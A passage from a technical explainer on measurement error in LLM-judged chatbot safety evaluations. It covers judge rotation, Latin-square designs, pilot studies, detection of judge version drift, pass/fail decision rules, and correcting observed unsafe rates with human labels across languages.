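A D study treats the variance components as known, but a small pilot estimates some of them poorly. Suppose the judge component of 16 in the invented example came from a pilot with only three judges. Even with no other noise, a 90% interval for that component would run from about 5 to 312. The projected standard error of 3.5 points for five languages, three judge prompts and three judges could then be between 2.9 and 10.5. The top of that range is unlikely for a system with a 10% unsafe rate, but data from three judges are not enough to rule it out. An evaluator should therefore repeat the projection with a low and a high value for each poorly estimated component.

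Which design change helps most is more stable across models than how much it helps. In simulations, Messing projected one model's error variance using components from another. The projections were off by 55 to 59% when the components came from a less noisy model, and by 127 to 154% when they came from a noisier one. Yet the design change that looked most useful was the wrong choice in only 9 to 13% of simulations. Components from another model can therefore help in deciding whether to add judges or judge prompts first, but not how many to add.

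The formulas also leave out the errors that judges share, and adding many more judges does little to remove them. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that 32 judges deciding how pairs of sentences relate were equivalent to only about two independent judges, no more than Kohli's panel of nine was.

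## Spreading a fixed budget of judge calls

A fully crossed design requires one judge call for each combination of item, language, judge prompt and judge. AILuminate's private test set contains 12,000 requests, according to Messing. With five languages, three judge prompts and three judges, an evaluator would need 48,000 translated items and 540,000 verdicts for each system.

Most of those verdicts would add little precision. Messing projected the standard error of the safe rate for 360 designs, starting from 141 items scored once by one judge under one prompt. Using three prompts and three judges cuts the standard error by 49% but takes nine times as many judge calls. The full design takes 120 times as many calls as the starting design and lowers the error by only another 3% to 5%, depending on the version of the paper. Some designs had a 9% lower standard error than the starting design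 with no more calls, because they used fewer items and more judges. An evaluator can save much more by giving different items to different judges.

### Three ways to assign judges

*CyclicJudge* compares three ways to use a fixed number of judge calls to estimate the average score that a whole panel of judges would give a system. Suppose there are *n* requests, *K* judges on the panel and *B* judge calls per request. Let σ²ₐ be the variance between the system's repeated answers to one request, σ²ⱼ the variance between the judges' average scores, and σ²ₑ the remaining variance, including noise and disagreements about particular answers.

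If all *K* judges score every answer, *B* calls cover only *B*/*K* answers. Differences in severity cancel because every judge has the same weight. Averaging over *B*/*K* answers leaves a variance of *K*σ²ₐ/*B*, and averaging over *B* verdicts leaves σ²ₑ/*B*. Dividing by the number of requests gives

$$V_{\text{all}} = \frac{K\sigma^2_a + \sigma^2_e}{nB}$$

The system could instead write a new answer for every call, with one randomly chosen judge scoring each answer. The same budget then covers *B* answers per request. However, strict judges may by chance score more answers than lenient ones, so severity adds to the error:

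$$V_{\text{random}} = \frac{\sigma^2_a + \sigma^2_j + \sigma^2_e}{nB}$$

Rotation also uses a new answer for every call, but the judges take turns. Each judge scores the same number of answers, so severity cancels again:

$$V_{\text{rotation}} = \frac{\sigma^2_a + \sigma^2_e}{nB}$$

Rotation is therefore never worse than the other two methods. Using all judges beats random assignment only if σ²ⱼ is greater than (*K* − 1)σ²ₐ. The formulas leave out the variance between requests, which is the same for all three methods if they use the same requests.

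Judges can also take turns across requests, so rotation works even with one call per request. If the number of calls isn't a multiple of *K*, some judges score one extra answer, which hardly matters in a large test. The evaluator should shuffle the requests first, because if a list cycles through five hazard categories in a fixed order, each of five judges would score only one category, and the analyst could not tell a strict judge from a category with many unsafe answers.

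### What rotation achieved on MT-Bench

In the experiments, five models each answered MT-Bench's 80 questions ten times. The same five models then scored every answer from 1 to 10. With one judge and one answer per question, the choice of judge accounted for over 94% of the variance in each model's average score.

The next table compares four ways of allocating 80 judge calls, using the published variance components for Qwen 2.5 7B, the system with the largest judge variance. The comparison includes the variance between questions, and each question gets one answer.

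| Use of 80 judge calls | Standard error |
|---|---|
| One judge scores 80 questions | 0.99 points |
| All five judges score 16 questions | 0.36 points |
| A random judge scores each of 80 questions | 0.23 points |
| Five judges take turns on 80 questions | 0.20 points |

Most of the improvement comes from using several judges at all, and rotation adds a little more.

With five calls per question, rotation had 27 to 40% less variance than random assignment, depending on the system. Those percentages exclude the variance between questions, which also matters if the conclusion should extend to other questions. With that variance included, the published components imply a reduction of only 8 to 14%.

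Rotation also made rankings more stable. With five calls per question, the top-ranked system differed from the full panel's in 51% of resamples with a single judge, 33% with random assignment, 27% with all five judges and 20% with rotation. With 50 calls per question, the rate fell to 0.2% with rotation but stayed at about 50% with a single judge.

The choice of method mattered less on MindEval, which scores simulated mental health support sessions for qualities including empathy and safety. The top-ranked system changed in about 20% of resamples with a single judge, and never with any of the three multi-judge methods. Repeated sessions with the same simulated patient received similar scores, so producing more of them added little. The formulas count only judge calls, not the cost of producing answers. If each answer is a long conversation or an expensive task, having every judge score the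 same few answers may cost less overall than rotation.

### What rotation cannot cancel

Rotating judges corrects for each judge's severity only relative to the panel's average. If all five judges overlook a type of harm, the average will not reflect it. The models also judged their own answers, so the average includes any favouritism towards themselves. Qwen scored itself level with the top system, although the full panel ranked it last.

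In generalizability theory terms, the method treats the judges as fixed. If the five judges instead represent a larger universe of judges, the choice of panel adds error. For Qwen, this would raise the standard error in the last row of the table from 0.20 to about 0.53 points. Rotation gives the panel's verdict with few judge calls, but only a larger panel makes the result less dependent on which judges were chosen.

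Rotation also averages disagreements about particular answers but does not cancel them. In Messing's safety data, these disagreements were large, and differences in severity accounted for less than 1% of the variance in a single verdict. Rotation would therefore have reduced the variance by only about 1% compared with random assignment. Either method would still avoid giving one judge's severity full weight in the safe rate.

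### More items or more judges?

Messing's original projections favoured doubling the number of items, while *CyclicJudge* found that the choice of judge mattered far more than anything else. Much of the conflict comes from whether the definition of error includes judges' general severity. The table shows how much doubling the items would reduce the error variance under each definition.

| Data | Severity left out | Severity counted |
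|---|---|---|
| Messing: safety verdicts, three judges | 39% | about 22% |
| *CyclicJudge*: Qwen on MT-Bench, one judge | 50% | about 2% |

Messing's original projection used the first definition, and *CyclicJudge* uses the second whenever the evaluator calls only some of the judges on the panel. The remaining gap, between 22% and 2%, comes from real differences between the studies. Messing averaged over three judges, which flagged similar numbers of answers.

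In system comparisons, the number of extra items needed to replace a judge depends on the target generalizability coefficient. For MT-Bench with its own scoring instructions, *Ask Which, Not How Good* projected that reaching .75 would take either two judges scoring 30 questions or one judge scoring 77. Reaching .78 would take three judges with 30 questions or one judge with 209. One judge would not reach .80 with any number of questions.

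Once calls rotate among several judges, extra calls should usually go to new questions rather than repeated answers. For Qwen, 400 calls spread over 80 questions give a standard error of 0.15 points, while one call for each of 400 similar questions would give 0.09.

### A Latin square for languages, prompts and judges

Judges can rotate together with languages and judge prompts. Three of each make 27 combinations, but a *Latin square* uses only nine of them. Each cell in the table shows which judge (A, B or C) scores that combination of language and prompt.

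| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | A | B | C |
| Hindi | B | C | A |
| Swahili | C | A | B |

Each judge works once in every language and once with every prompt. Every language and every prompt therefore counts equally in a judge's average, so a language with strict verdicts does not make one judge look stricter than another.

The nine cells also give almost as much precision as the full design. The next table uses the variance components from the earlier invented example with 500 items and an unsafe rate of 10%.

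| Design | Judge calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One language, one prompt, one judge | 500 | 7.2 points |
| Latin square, each item in one cell | 500 | 3.8 points |
| Latin square, each item in all nine cells | 4,500 | 3.7 points |
| All 27 combinations for each item | 13,500 | 3.7 points |

The Latin square does so well because it includes every pairing of language and prompt, language and judge, and prompt and judge exactly once. The main effects and two-way interactions of these three facets therefore average out as much as they would over all 27 combinations. Only the three-way interaction, the noise and the terms that involve items average out less. Putting each item in one cell also reduces the number of translations from 1,000 to about 333.

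In a Latin square, more judges do not require more calls. Ten languages, ten prompts and ten judges form a square of 100 cells. With five items in each cell, 500 calls would give a standard error of 2.3 points. The earlier crossed design, with five languages, three prompts and three judges, needs 22,500 calls and has a standard error of 3.5 points. The difficulty is finding ten acceptable judges and ten equivalent prompts.

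These designs are better for estimating average scores than for ranking individual answers. If different judges score different answers, an answer can score lower just because it went to a strict judge. In Kishore's artificial data, giving each text its own randomly chosen judge and wording would lower the generalizability coefficient for one rating from .74 to .67.

### Confounding and the fully crossed subset

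With nine cells, the analyst cannot separate main effects from interactions. Suppose the three judges are equally strict, but the rate of unsafe verdicts is 16% for English with prompt 1, Hindi with prompt 3 and Swahili with prompt 2, and 7% for every other combination of language and prompt. Each language and each prompt still averages 10%.

With all 27 combinations, every judge would average 10%. In the Latin square, judge A scores all three strict combinations, so A averages 16% while B and C average 7%. The analyst would conclude that A is much stricter, although the entire difference comes from the interaction between language and prompt. Scoring more items would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it.

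A small, fully crossed subset fixes the problem. The evaluator could put 40 of the 500 items through all 27 combinations and each of the other 460 through only one. This takes 1,080 + 460 = 1,540 calls, about 11% of the full design. In the crossed subset, all three judges would flag similar numbers of answers, and the same combinations of language and prompt would be noticeably strict under every judge. REML can fit one model to both parts of the data.

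If 10% of answers are unsafe, however, 40 randomly chosen items would include only about four unsafe answers. The evaluator may want to add borderline answers to the subset and weight them less in the analysis, so that the variance components still describe the full test.

The same idea helps when each language has its own specialist judge. In a *linked design*, some judges score items in two languages, so the analyst can start to separate judge effects from language effects. For example, if the Hindi judge can also read English, it and the English judge can score the same English items, which shows how much their severity differs on English text. The link is weaker if the Hindi judge is less reliable in English.

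### A pilot, a projection and a main run

The Latin square requires variance components that it estimates poorly, so the evaluator should first run a small crossed pilot. Messing recommends three levels of pilot.

| Goal | Minimum size |
|---|---|
| Find the largest source of variance | 30 items, 2 wordings, 3 runs (180 calls, under $1) |
| Get usable estimates of the components | 30 items, 3 wordings, 5 runs (450 calls) |
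| Get intervals close to 95% coverage | The same, plus at least a second judge on some of the items |

The call counts are for one judge at one temperature. A pilot for safety scores needs more than one judge, because with only one, disagreement between judges about particular answers would look like a difference between the answers.

Messing tested the approach on the political-ideology data by treating 30 items and three wordings as a pilot. The pilot had 4,050 verdicts for each scoring method and cost about $16, compared with 54,000 verdicts and $75 for the full study. The error variance projected from the pilot was within 6% of the full study's result for choosing between two responses, but 26% too low for the five-point scale. The pilot correctly identified the largest components for both methods. Because the pilot was part of the full data set and used the same three judges, the comparison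 doesn't show how well a pilot would predict results with other judges.

None of these pilots varied language. A four-facet pilot might use 40 items, three languages, six wordings and four judges, which takes 2,880 calls. Repeating a quarter of them to measure noise would bring the total to 3,600. At Messing's average price per call, that would cost less than a dollar, though judges that write out their reasoning would cost more. Someone would also have to check the 80 translated items. With only three languages and four judges, the estimates of the language and judge main effects would still be rough.

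A pilot can also reveal faults in the scoring method, such as position bias. In Messing's pilot, the judges picked the second of two responses about 81% of the time, so Messing balanced the order in the full study.

The evaluator then uses the D study to choose how many items, languages, prompts and judges to include in the main run, which can follow a Latin square with a crossed subset. The crossed subset provides new estimates of the variance components, which are used to calculate the final standard error. If the budget allows only one judge and one prompt, an interval that uses the pilot's variance components is still more accurate than one based on item sampling alone. As Messing points out, the pilot does not make the score itself more precise. That requires several judges and prompts in the main run.

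### Rechecking after a judge update

The variance components describe particular versions of the judges. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 AI judges score 977 Brazilian exam essays from 0 to 1,000 and compared five pairs of older and newer models, finding that severity changed in every pair. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. A team that updated its judge between two tests could easily mistake a change in the judge's severity for a change in the system being tested.

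To tell a change in the judge from a change in the chatbot, *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes a set of *anchor* items with human labels. The anchors never change, so a change in their average score must come from the judge. If a chatbot's unsafe rate rises from 8% to 12% and the judge's verdicts on the anchors stay the same, the chatbot's answers have probably become less safe. If the unsafe rate on the anchors also rises by four points, the judge probably caused the increase.

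In Sunkavalli's data, rescoring 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, took about 100 essays. Safe-or-unsafe verdicts carry less information than scores out of 1,000, so detecting a shift in them takes more anchors. If an update makes a judge flag an extra 4% of answers and clears none it previously flagged, about 200 anchors give an 80% chance of detecting the change.

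Besides shifting the average score, a new judge version can give nearly every item the same score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared older and newer versions of three open-weight judges on machine-learning research proposals. The newer version of Mistral Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments about each proposal, so a reader checking only its explanations might not have noticed the problem.

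Zhang and Yang recommend an audit of about 200 calls before a new version of a judge scores anything important. If the new version gives nearly everything the same score, the evaluator should not use it. If it changes the order of the items by more than repeated runs of one version would, the evaluator should rescore the old items with the new version. If only the average has moved, a correction is enough. Zhang and Yang set the thresholds for these decisions after seeing some of their data, but the rules gave sensible diagnoses for two later pairs of models.

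The anchors should resemble the items in the real test. Zhang and Yang chose half of their anchors because they were clearly sound or clearly flawed. The newer Gemma judge was stricter than its predecessor by 0.30 standard deviations on all the anchors together, but by only 0.11 on the wider set of proposals. Borderline answers help detect a change, but a random sample gives a better estimate of its size.

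Using several judges limits the effect of a change in any one of them. If one of five judges in a rotation becomes five points stricter, the overall unsafe rate rises by only one point. The evaluator should also save each judge's anchor scores from the start, because the old version may not be available later. One of Sunkavalli's 12 judges became inaccessible partway through the study.

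## From a dependable score to a correct safety verdict

Developers and regulators use safety scores to decide, for example, whether to release a chatbot. Suppose a chatbot passes only if the one-sided 95% upper bound on its unsafe rate is below 15%. The bound is the observed rate plus 1.645 standard errors. Under this rule, a chatbot whose universe score is 15% or more should pass at most 5% of the time.

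### The pass rule applied to the 500-item example

In the invented example with 500 items, the observed unsafe rate is 10%. Whether the chatbot passes depends on how many languages, judge prompts and judges the evaluator averaged over.

| Languages | Judge prompts | Judges | Upper bound | Result | Highest observed rate that would pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 21.8% | Fail | 3.2% |
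| 5 | 3 | 3 | 15.8% | Fail | 9.2% |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 14.4% | Pass | 10.6% |

If the evaluator counted only item sampling as error, the bound for the first design would be 12.2% and the chatbot would pass. But with one language, one prompt and one judge, a chatbot with a universe score of exactly 15% would pass this version of the rule about 38% of the time, rather than 5%.

In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) treat this kind of rule as a hypothesis test. The test assumes that the failure rate is at or above the limit, and the system passes only if the data reject that assumption. The rule fixes the risk of passing an unsafe system at 5%, but the risk of failing a safe one depends on the design. A chatbot with a universe score of 10% would pass about 17% of the time with the first design, 41% with the second and 59% with the third.

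These bounds are too low, because the multiplier of 1.645 is right only when the evaluator knows the standard error. An evaluator who estimates it from three judges and three prompts needs a larger multiplier. Satterthwaite's approximation, a standard way to find one, raises the bound to about 17% for the second design and 14.8% for the third, which still narrowly passes. The first design has only one level of each facet, so its bound depends entirely on variance components from a pilot.

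The evaluator should choose the judges, prompts and limit before seeing any results. Otherwise a developer could keep changing judges until the chatbot passed. Feng, Shen and colleagues similarly advise using separate data to choose the judge.

### The cut-score index Φ(λ)

Generalizability theory has its own index for decisions based on a cut-off. Written Φ(λ), where λ is the cut-off, it adapts the dependability coefficient to scores that lie near or far from that point. When the answers are the object of measurement, it is

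$$\Phi(\lambda) = \frac{\sigma^2_i + (\mu - \lambda)^2}{\sigma^2_i + (\mu - \lambda)^2 + \sigma^2(\Delta)}$$

Here σ²ᵢ is the variance between answers, μ is the average score and σ²(Δ) is the absolute error variance. Φ(λ) equals Φ when the cut-off is at the average. It rises as the cut-off moves away from the average, because a given error is then less likely to move a typical answer across the cut-off. In Kishore's artificial data, with one judge and one wording, Φ(λ) is .67 when the cut-off is at the average, .80 when it is one point away and .91 when it is two points away.

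Readers can mistake Φ(λ) for the probability of a correct decision because it lies between 0 and 1 and concerns a pass mark. Louis Yiven Zhu tested that reading in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, published in September 2026. Zhu assembled short science answers from prepared sentences, so the correct verdict on each of ten checklist points was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 then decided which points each answer contained. The next table covers the 180 answers with readable verdicts. *Gold* verdicts are the known correct ones.

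| Points needed to pass | Judge's pass/fail accuracy | Φ(λ) from the judge's verdicts | Φ(λ) from the gold verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.961 | 0.741 | 0.676 |
| 5 | 0.928 | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| 6 | 0.900 | 0.516 | 0.541 |
| 7 | 0.917 | 0.608 | 0.673 |

Φ(λ) was 0.22 to 0.38 below the judge's accuracy. Even a scorer that made no mistakes would get a Φ(λ) of only 0.54 to 0.68 (last column). The checklist lines were the facet in this design, so the index counted it as error that an answer might have scored differently on ten other lines. The index had no separate term for the judge's mistakes.

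With a pass mark of 4 or 5, the judge had a higher Φ(λ) than the gold verdicts. It was lenient by about half a point per answer, which raised the average score from 5.5 to 6.0, further from those pass marks. With a pass mark of 6 or 7, the same leniency moved the average closer to the pass mark and lowered Φ(λ).

### Why the answer set changes a reliability coefficient

Zhu found a similar problem with KR-20, an older coefficient that measures how consistently the lines of a yes-or-no checklist separate high-scoring answers from low-scoring ones. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the gold verdicts, although the judge was wrong on 4.7% of checklist lines.

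The match is partly a coincidence. When Zhu added random errors to the gold verdicts at the judge's error rates, KR-20 fell to 0.470 on average. The judge's real errors clustered in particular answers and questions. Errors repeated within an answer look like a real difference between answers, so the clustering raised the coefficient back to 0.522. With only 13 questions left in the analysis, the data also can't rule out a true difference of up to about 0.07 in either direction. Still, the example shows that a judge with errors and a scorer without them can have the same KR-20.

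The spread in answer quality had a much larger effect. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.7%, KR-20 was 0.01 when all answers had the same expected quality and 0.68 when their quality varied widely. KR-20 was almost the same with a wide spread and a 20% error rate (0.457) as with a narrower spread and a 10% error rate (0.451).

Eρ² and Φ depend on this spread too, so they can be low when systems are closely matched. A judge tested on a mix of polite refusals and detailed bomb-making instructions will have a higher coefficient than the same judge tested only on borderline answers. Zhu therefore objects to Choi and colleagues treating a marginal reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge.

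Zhu proposes calculating every coefficient a second time on gold labels. If an error-free scorer gets nearly the same value, evaluators can learn little about the judge from the coefficient. They should also report how many answers they used and how much those answers varied. To describe the judge itself, they need its error rates in each direction. Zhu's judge credited answers with 10.4% of the points they lacked and missed 0.1% of the points they contained. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a team would know which lines to rewrite.

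### When shared errors count as signal

Suppose 20% of a chatbot's answers are unsafe and every acceptable judge misses the same half of them. If there are no false alarms, every judge reports that 10% are unsafe. Because the judges agree perfectly, the only measured uncertainty comes from item sampling. With 500 items, the upper bound on the reported rate is about 12%, and the chatbot passes.

Kishore built a milder version of this problem into the artificial data by making all the AI scores, but not the human ones, favour longer texts. The average over three judges and four wordings had a generalizability coefficient of .93 and correlated at .88 with the average human score. The variance between texts was 1.089 for the AI scores and 0.871 for the human scores, partly because the effect of length counted as signal. Kishore detected the bias only by testing whether the gap between AI and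 human scores depended on length. The gap grew by 0.23 points for each standard deviation increase in length.

Safety judges can share a definition of "unsafe" that differs from the evaluator's. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* gave 13 judges altered safety policies, one of which treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any sexual content as unsafe. On requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, following the altered policies required changing more than 15% of verdicts, but the judges changed about 5%. They were about as accurate with the ordinary policy as with no policy.

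The judges could apply the altered policies. When the researchers kept the same definitions but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "class A" and "class B", the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts as they had with the original labels. This suggests that the judges had learned a fixed concept of safety in training, and that the original labels triggered it. An evaluator who averaged over many wordings of an unusual policy could therefore get a precise estimate of the unsafe rate under a policy other than the intended one.

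Errors that judges share also may not cancel out when their scores are averaged. When all nine of Kohli's judges were wrong about a pair of sentences, about half of their errors involved wrongly choosing "contradiction", although that was the correct label for only 16.5% of the pairs. Similarly, if judges in safety tests tended to accept harmful answers that begin with a warning, they would lower the measured unsafe rate each time.

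### Correcting an observed rate

Human labels can measure such errors. The *detection rate* is the share of truly unsafe answers that the judge flags, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of safe answers that it flags. Together they determine the observed rate:

$$\text{observed} = \text{detection} \times \text{true} + \text{false alarm} \times (1 - \text{true})$$

Solving for the true rate gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

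$$\text{true} = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{false alarm}}{\text{detection} - \text{false alarm}}$$

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives this form of the formula for AI judges, provided they flag bad answers more often than good ones. The table shows the corrected rate when the judge flags 10% of answers.

| Detection rate | 2% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
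| 90% | 9.1% | 5.9% |
| 80% | 10.3% | 6.7% |
| 50% | 16.7% | 11.1% |

For example, a judge might detect 50% of unsafe answers and wrongly flag 2% of safe ones. If 167 of 1,000 answers are unsafe, it flags about 83 of those and 17 of the 833 safe answers, or 10% of the total. If the judge detects 80% of unsafe answers in English but 50% in Hindi, and flags 10% of answers in each language, the true unsafe rate is below the 15% limit in English and above it in Hindi.

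*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the raw rate is too high when the true rate is low and too low when the true rate is high. For a judge with 80% detection and 2% false alarms, misses and false alarms cancel out at a true rate of 9.1%. With 50% detection, they cancel out at 3.8%, so the judge would understate the risk of most chatbots that came near the limit.

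A judge's overall accuracy can hide weak detection, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out. If 10% of answers are unsafe, a judge that never flags anything is 90% accurate. *Youden's J*, the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, is more useful. It is zero for that judge, so the correction, which divides by J, cannot be computed.

Correction also changes what the evaluator estimates, from the universe score, which is an average over acceptable judges, to the rate the human labellers would have found. A judge's strictness then adds no error, provided the labels measure its error rates under the same prompt and in the same language. Uncertainty about those error rates replaces the variance between judges.

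### How many human labels are enough

Feng, Shen and colleagues correct the limit instead of the observed rate. With a 2% false alarm rate, a true rate of 15% would produce an observed rate of 13.7% if the judge caught 80% of unsafe answers, and 9.2% if it caught 50%. They then lower this limit further to allow for sampling error in the judge's verdicts and in the labels. With 500 verdicts from one judge and a separate set of 200 labelled answers, 30 of them unsafe, the observed rate would have to be below about 10.3% to pass if the judge caught 80%, and below about 5.8% if it caught 50%.

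Collecting more judge verdicts helps only up to a point, because the uncertainty in the human labels remains. The evaluator could also ignore the judge and calculate the unsafe rate directly from 200 random human labels. A third option is to refine that human-label rate with the judge's verdicts on the unlabelled answers, which makes it more precise. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) uses an estimator of this kind.

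The table shows, for each option, how far below 15% the estimated true rate must be for the chatbot to pass. The figures come from the formulas of Kim and of Feng, Shen and colleagues, assuming 200 labels and a 2% false-alarm rate.

| Judge verdicts | Detection rate | Margin with the correction formula | Margin with a combined estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, human labels only | – | 4.2 points | 4.2 points |
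| 500 | 80% | 4.4 points | 3.2 points |
| 500 | 50% | 7.2 points | 3.7 points |
| Unlimited | 80% | 3.0 points | 2.4 points |
| Unlimited | 50% | 5.6 points | 3.3 points |

With the correction formula, using 500 verdicts from the better judge gives a slightly less precise estimate than using no judge, and the weaker judge doesn't help even with unlimited verdicts. The combined estimator is always more precise than using no judge, because it gives a poor judge's verdicts little weight. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found combined estimators more precise than the correction formula.

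The correction formula does have the advantage of staying valid when the labelled set contains a different share of unsafe answers from the test, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. An evaluator can therefore add unsafe answers to the labelled set on purpose. For a combined estimator, the labelled set must be a random sample of the test answers, or be drawn with known probabilities that the evaluator can correct for.

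Studies of real judges give mixed results on whether the formula is worth using. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and human labels alone gave a lower variance than corrected verdicts for all seven. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the judges for which the two variances were closest. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough for correction to be the better choice.

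Kim provides a formula for planning the number of labels. Let *n*\* be the number of human labels that would be enough without a judge, *N* the number of answers the judge scores, and *R*² the share of variance in the human labels that the judge's verdicts explain. The number of labels needed is

$$n = \frac{N}{1 + \dfrac{N/n^* - 1}{1 - R^2}}$$

With a target of 200, an *R*² of .70 and 2,000 judged answers, 65 labels are enough. Judging more answers cannot reduce the number of labels needed below *n*\*(1 − *R*²), which is 60 here. For the judges in the earlier example, with an observed rate of 10%, *R*² would be about .62 at 80% detection, which would require 81 labels, and about .36 at 50% detection, which would require 134.

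These figures can be too optimistic for rare harms. At an unsafe rate of 10%, 65 random labels would include only six or seven unsafe answers, too few for the normal approximation behind the formula. The evaluator also has to estimate *R*² in a pilot, and will collect too few labels if that estimate is too high.

Comparing two systems usually takes more labels than rating one. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used 48 labelled answers for each of two versions of a system to correct the difference between them. The 95% interval ran from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points, too wide to show which version was better.

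### One pooled verdict or one verdict per language

Suppose a chatbot works in five languages and the judge flags 10% of answers in each. The judge wrongly flags 2% of safe answers in every language, but it catches 80% of unsafe answers in four languages and only 50% in the fifth. The true rates of unsafe answers are then 10.3% in the first four languages and 16.7% in the fifth, which average 11.5%. Before allowing for sampling error, the chatbot meets the limit on average but not in the fifth language.

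A labelled set that represents all five languages would show a pooled detection rate of about 71%. Applying that rate to the pooled data gives the correct average of 11.5%. Applying it to the fifth language also gives 11.5%, but the true rate there is 16.7%. Pooled labels can therefore support a pooled verdict but not a separate verdict for each language.

For a pooled verdict, the evaluator has to decide how much each language counts, for example equally or in proportion to its users. Most of the labels can then go to the languages where the judge is weak. In Kim's example with two groups of 500 answers, *R*² is .8 in the first and .3 in the second. The design with the fewest labels uses 94, with 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. A design that takes most of its labels from the first group needs 195 for the same precision.

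A separate verdict for each language requires enough items, judges and labels in that language. In the 500-item example, the standard error for a single language is 3.6 points with three prompts and three judges, because the language-by-judge interaction no longer averages out over languages. At an observed rate of 10%, the upper bound is 16.0%. Using five prompts and five judges lowers it to 14.7%. Neither bound accounts for a shift that all judges share in that language.

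Labels are the larger expense. Estimating a detection rate of 80% to within 10 points takes about 60 unsafe answers. If 10% of answers are unsafe, an evaluator would have to label about 600 random answers to find that many, or 6,000 for ten languages. Spreading 200 labels over ten languages would give about two unsafe answers in each. With so few, corrected rates can be impossible. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether products recommended by AI systems existed in a catalogue. One catalogue had only three labelled examples of nonexistent products, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero.

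Borrowing error rates from English would save most of this work, but it can reverse a verdict. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested the same shortcut between two AI models answering biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but when Fiedler corrected both models' scores with shared error rates, Gemma appeared 33 points less accurate, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. The judge's Youden's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Borrowed rates are most dangerous where the judge is weakest, because the error in a correction grows as J shrinks.

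Fiedler recommends comparing J between groups before sharing error rates, but a small difference does not guarantee a safe result. On maths questions, the intervals for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction still produced a clear gap between two models that were almost equally accurate.

Some judges may work equally well in several languages. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compared an AI judge with a human annotator on 185 responses in English, Chinese and a mixture of languages. Cohen's kappa for unsafe answers was 0.86, and the paper reports stable agreement across the three language forms. This supports using the same error rates for this judge across these forms, but with one annotator and 55 to 75 responses per form, the check could have missed a moderate difference. Many studies report no such check. *Challenges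 and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* describes several that pooled their reliability figures or never measured the judge's reliability.

Evaluators can get labels with less work by translating one labelled set into every language, since a faithful translation of an unsafe answer is usually still unsafe. They can then measure detection in Hindi without labelling hundreds of new Hindi answers. But the translated set would lack problems that arise only in newly generated answers, such as a chatbot mixing two languages. Some labels may also differ from place to place. In the joint test by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, one Cantonese request was meant to test copyright violations with T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The annotators applied Canadian law, under which the copyright had already expired, so the request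 no longer tested a violation.

The evaluator must also decide how to combine the separate verdicts. If the chatbot has to pass in every language, testing each at the 5% level is strict enough, because a chatbot that is over the limit in even one language has at most a 5% chance of passing there. Publishing a list of the languages that passed is riskier, because if the true rate were exactly 15% in ten languages and the tests were independent, at least one would pass by chance 40% of the time. Testing each language at the 0.5% level would reduce that to about 5%, but the bounds would be wider and more languages would lack enough evidence to pass.
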